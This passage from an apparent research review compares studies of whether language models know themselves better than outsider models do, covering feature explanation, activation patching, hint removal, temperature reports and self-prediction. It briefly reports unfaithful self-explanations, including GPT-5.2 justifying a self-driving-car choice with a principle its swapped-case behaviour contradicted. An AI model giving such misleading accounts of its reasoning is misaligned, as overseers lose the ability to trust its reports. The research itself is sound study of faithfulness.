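| Llama-3.1-8B (the target) | same model | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 96.6% | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 85.3% | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, aligned beforehand | 21.5% | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, not aligned | not given | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 70.3 | 21.1 |

The target beat both Qwen3-8B and a Llama model almost nine times its size. Self-explanation also needed less data. With 0.8% of the training features, the target reached 71% of its final performance on one of the scores for new features, while Qwen reached 35% of its own, lower final performance. Li and colleagues conclude that privileged access improves a model's explanations.

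But the target did not outperform the models most closely related to it. Llama-3-8B, an earlier model with the same architecture, described the target's features as well as the target did. When Li and colleagues repeated the test with Gemma-2-9B as the target, the version of Gemma-2-9B further trained to follow instructions scored 57.1, compared with 43.5 for Gemma-2-9B itself and 34.5 for Llama-3.1-8B.

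These feature descriptions don't qualify as privileged self-knowledge under the definition used for judging correctness. Llama-3-8B is about as able as the target and had the same evidence and everything else the target had. Li and colleagues' own analysis indicates that similarity to the target was what helped, since explainers whose activations more closely resembled the target's generally gave better descriptions.

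The two results for the 70-billion-parameter model suggest why. A feature reaches the explainer as a list of numbers in the target's internal code, which a model with different activations has to learn to translate while it learns to write descriptions. When Li and colleagues trained the translation beforehand, the large model's score on new features rose from 63.9 to 74.1, so much of its disadvantage came from the form of the evidence. Every explainer got the same numbers, as the first premise requires, but the second premise failed because some explainers had to learn how to read them first.

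Llama-3-8B may be too similar to the target to count as an outsider. If it shares almost all of the target's internal code, it may also share whatever access the target has to itself. In that case, the experiment can't distinguish self-access from similarity. Distinguishing them would require facts on which the target and its relatives differ, such as features that exist in Llama-3.1-8B and have no close counterpart in Llama-3-8B.

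The results of two further tests by Li and colleagues are harder to attribute to reading the code. In the first, activation patching, the experimenter replaces some of the target's activations on "Paris is the capital of" with activations from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer must predict whether the target's answer will change, and to what. In the second, the experimenter adds a hint such as "The answer is B" to a multiple-choice question, and the explainer must predict what the target would answer without the hint. The table gives the percentage of predictions that were exactly right for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

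| Test | Qwen on Qwen | Llama on Qwen | Llama on Llama | Qwen on Llama | Self-advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 64.0 | 54.1 | 48.6 | 41.7 | +8.4 |
| Removing a hint | 83.4 | 58.1 | 63.8 | 56.7 | +16.2 |

The hint test involves only text, so no translation was necessary. In the patching test, Li and colleagues also trained versions of the self-explainers that never received the inserted activations. These scored 59.9 for Qwen and 45.2 for Llama, still better than the other model did when given the activations. The advantage must therefore come at least partly from something other than access to the activations, and self-simulation is an obvious candidate. A model can predict how its answer would change without the hint by working out which letter it would choose on its own, and the other model would often choose a different one.

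These results are strong and hold in both directions. But Li and colleagues compared only Qwen and Llama in these tests, so a closely related model might again do as well as the target.

### Explanations that help others predict

Both of those studies needed special training to bring out the advantage. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) looked for the same advantage in the explanations that models give without such training. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on seven datasets. In a typical case, a model reads a patient's description, says whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, then guesses what the first will say about a similar patient, both with and without seeing the explanation.

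Their measure is the share of the predictor's errors that the explanation removes:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For Claude Opus 4.5, predictors were right 74.0% of the time without its explanations and 81.4% with them. This gain of 7.4 percentage points is 28% of the largest gain possible, 26.0 points.

An explanation could help a predictor by pointing out what matters in the case, whichever model wrote it. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. They used the top three models in each family, and predictors unrelated to the target model or the model that wrote the replacement.

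| Target family | Gain from own explanation | Gain from another family's | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | +3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | +1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | +4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | +2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | +2.7 |

Every family's own explanations did better than an outside explainer's, and all five confidence intervals exclude zero. The advantage also held when the outside explainer was the stronger model. Some of the advantage might come from the private reasoning that many of these models write before they answer, but the Gemma 3 models write none and still had a small advantage.

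The differences are modest in practice. Without an explanation, predictors were wrong in slightly under 30% of cases, so a difference of 1.7 to 4.3 points in the gain is about 0.5 to 1.2 points of accuracy. An outsider's explanation produced 88–95% of the gain that the target's own did.

Each of these outsiders also knew only one answer by the target. An outsider that had studied a thousand of the target's past diagnoses might have learned how much weight it gives to age or chest pain. The study shows that self-explanations contain information that one answer doesn't reveal, but it doesn't show that an outsider couldn't get that information.

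It's also unclear whether the information comes from introspection. Suppose Gemma tends to treat age as decisive in heart disease. If someone asks it to justify a diagnosis, it will probably mention age, and it will probably rely on age again for the next patient. Because the same tendency produces the explanation and both diagnoses, the explanation helps predict the second diagnosis even if Gemma has no access to how it reached the first.

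Self-explanations can also mislead. Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of them led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma about a self-driving car, GPT-5.2 let the car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men.

### Where the advantage disappears

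The temperature study gives the simplest negative result. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote a sentence and then said whether their temperature was high or low. The researchers varied the temperature from 0 to 2 and asked for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the actual temperature was.

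In a second experiment, *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* compared these reports with guesses by other models that saw the same prompt and sentence. The models were no better at reporting their own temperature than other models were at guessing it, and neither did better than chance. This is good evidence against taking such reports at face value. It is weaker evidence about self-access in general, because temperature takes effect only after the network has computed its probabilities for the next word, so there may be nothing inside the network to report. Also, when every model scores at chance, comparing them can't show much about which knows more.

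*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) uses a more realistic task. The researchers searched for unexpected behaviour in models' replies to real users, then edited the prompts to find its causes. For example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 replies because it misread the parameter names "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only one of 30. Each experiment yields a claim that a given edit would change a given behaviour. The claim counts as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15.

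The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to judge such claims, each on claims about itself and on claims about the other. In both directions, the outsider judged the claims as well as the model they were about. In the main experiments, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B improved a good deal after training on claims about themselves, but neither clearly beat Claude Opus 4.8, a strong outsider that had no such training and had only read the conversation. On every set of new claims, their AUROC was within 0.03 of Claude's.

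The way the claims were selected may have put self-simulation at a disadvantage. Karvonen and colleagues filtered out unstable behaviour, such as a story's protagonist changing from "Sarah" to "Anna" after a trivial edit, because they didn't expect anyone to be able to predict it. The models in *Looking Inward* had their advantage in predicting arbitrary choices of this kind. But Karvonen and colleagues reached the same main conclusions without the filters, and a null result on behaviour with intelligible causes matters more to someone who wants to know why a model acted as it did.

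Another August 2026 study, *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026), had a less uniform result. It used nine kinds of question about a model's own behaviour. In one example, a misleading sentence added to a school mathematics problem changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten. Both models had predicted that the edit would not change their answers. Training with rewards for accurate predictions raised the overall scores of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B.

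Zeng and colleagues tested for self-access by training models to predict how often an edit would flip a target model's answer. Target models did not consistently predict themselves better than other models did. Qwen could predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama could, though Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B had an advantage in predicting themselves. They conclude that success depends at least as much on the predicting model's general ability as on whether the behaviour is its own.

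That conclusion is fair, but Qwen's win over Llama doesn't show that Llama lacks self-access, since Qwen may be the better predictor overall. A more relevant test is whether Qwen's lead is smaller when the two models predict Llama's behaviour than when they predict Qwen's. The result for Qwen and GPT-OSS is therefore a reason to treat the study's findings as mixed rather than negative.

Blandfort and Pawar's results on broader habits are more clearly negative. The models' forecasts of their own harmful behavior were no more accurate than their forecasts for AI agents in general.

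### What separates the results

The studies differ in too many ways for a count of positive and negative findings to mean much. The table lists the main differences among the six that compared a model with an outsider.

| Study | What the model predicts or explains | What the outsider gets | Outsider | Self-advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Looking Inward* | Property of a short response | Training on the target's behaviour | Another company's model | About 15 points |
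| *Looking Inward* | Reaction to "Are you sure?" | Training on the target's behaviour | Another company's model | None |
| Li and colleagues | Internal features | Training on the target's activations | Close relative | None |
| Li and colleagues | Answer after an intervention | Training on the outcomes | Another company's model | About 8 and 16 points |
| Mayne and colleagues | Reasons for an answer | One answer, no training | Another company's model | About 1 point of accuracy |
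| Temperature study | Temperature | One sentence, no training | Same or another company's model | None, all at chance |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Effect of an edit on a reply | Training on the outcomes | Another company's model | None |
| Zeng and colleagues | How often an edit flips an answer | Training on the outcomes | Another company's model | Inconsistent |

The large advantages all concern short answers from the target, such as a word, a number or a letter, as one would expect if the advantages come from self-simulation. Access to activations matters less than it might seem, since Li and colleagues found their largest advantage in a test that used only text. Training matters because untrained models are usually poor at these tasks, but Karvonen and colleagues' results show that it isn't sufficient.

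When a target beats a very different model, the reason could be self-access or just similarity, so a positive result needs a test against a close relative. If the very different model ties with the target, neither self-access nor similarity has helped much. The tie between Qwen and Llama in Karvonen and colleagues' study is therefore stronger evidence against self-access than a tie between two Llama models would be.

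### From predicting an answer to knowing whether it is right

Self-simulation would let the small model predict that its answer to the question about the third president will have "a" as its second character. But the model couldn't use it to find out that the third president was not James Monroe. The second character depends only on the answer, while correctness also depends on who the third president was. *Looking Inward* makes the same distinction between its own tasks and predictions of whether an answer will be true.

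By simulating its answer, a model can at best predict what it will say. An experimenter can give any outsider the same information by showing it the answer. In the grids from Xiao and colleagues, judges that were shown the answer had no advantage when judging their own answers.

Those grids also suggest that the models did not simulate their answers when they predicted their success. Both Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B judged their own answers noticeably less accurately when they couldn't see them. Hiding the answers should have made little difference if the models had simulated them. Many of the answers, like the film reviews, may have been too long to simulate.

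Self-simulation could help more if a model could predict how its probability was spread over several possible answers. If a model gives "James Monroe" a 40% chance, "Thomas Jefferson" 35% and "James Madison" 25%, there is good reason to doubt its answer. The self-trained models in *Looking Inward* could predict such spreads, at least over single characters, and the paper proposes that models might turn them into statements of confidence. Kim and Moon's finding that answer probabilities reflect a model's particular weaknesses fits this idea. But if a model would answer "James Monroe" 95% of the time, even accurate self-simulation would give no sign that the answer might be wrong.

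An outsider also has a much easier task when it predicts correctness. *Looking Inward* selected questions that different models answer differently, so that one model's responses would be little help in predicting another's. Models overlap a lot in which questions they get right, so an outsider can rely on its own difficulty with a question, which leaves the target less room to show an advantage. That may be why the self-advantage is about 15 percentage points of accuracy for the properties of short responses but only about 0.01 of AUROC for correctness, although the two scales are not directly comparable.

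Short factual questions would allow a direct test of whether the ability to predict one's own answers leads to the ability to predict whether they are correct. The target model, a closely related model and a model from another company could all train on the target's past answers and how they were marked. Each would then predict the target's answer to a new question and whether that answer will be correct. If the target outperformed the other two only at predicting its answers, it would have privileged access to what it will say but not to whether it will be correct.
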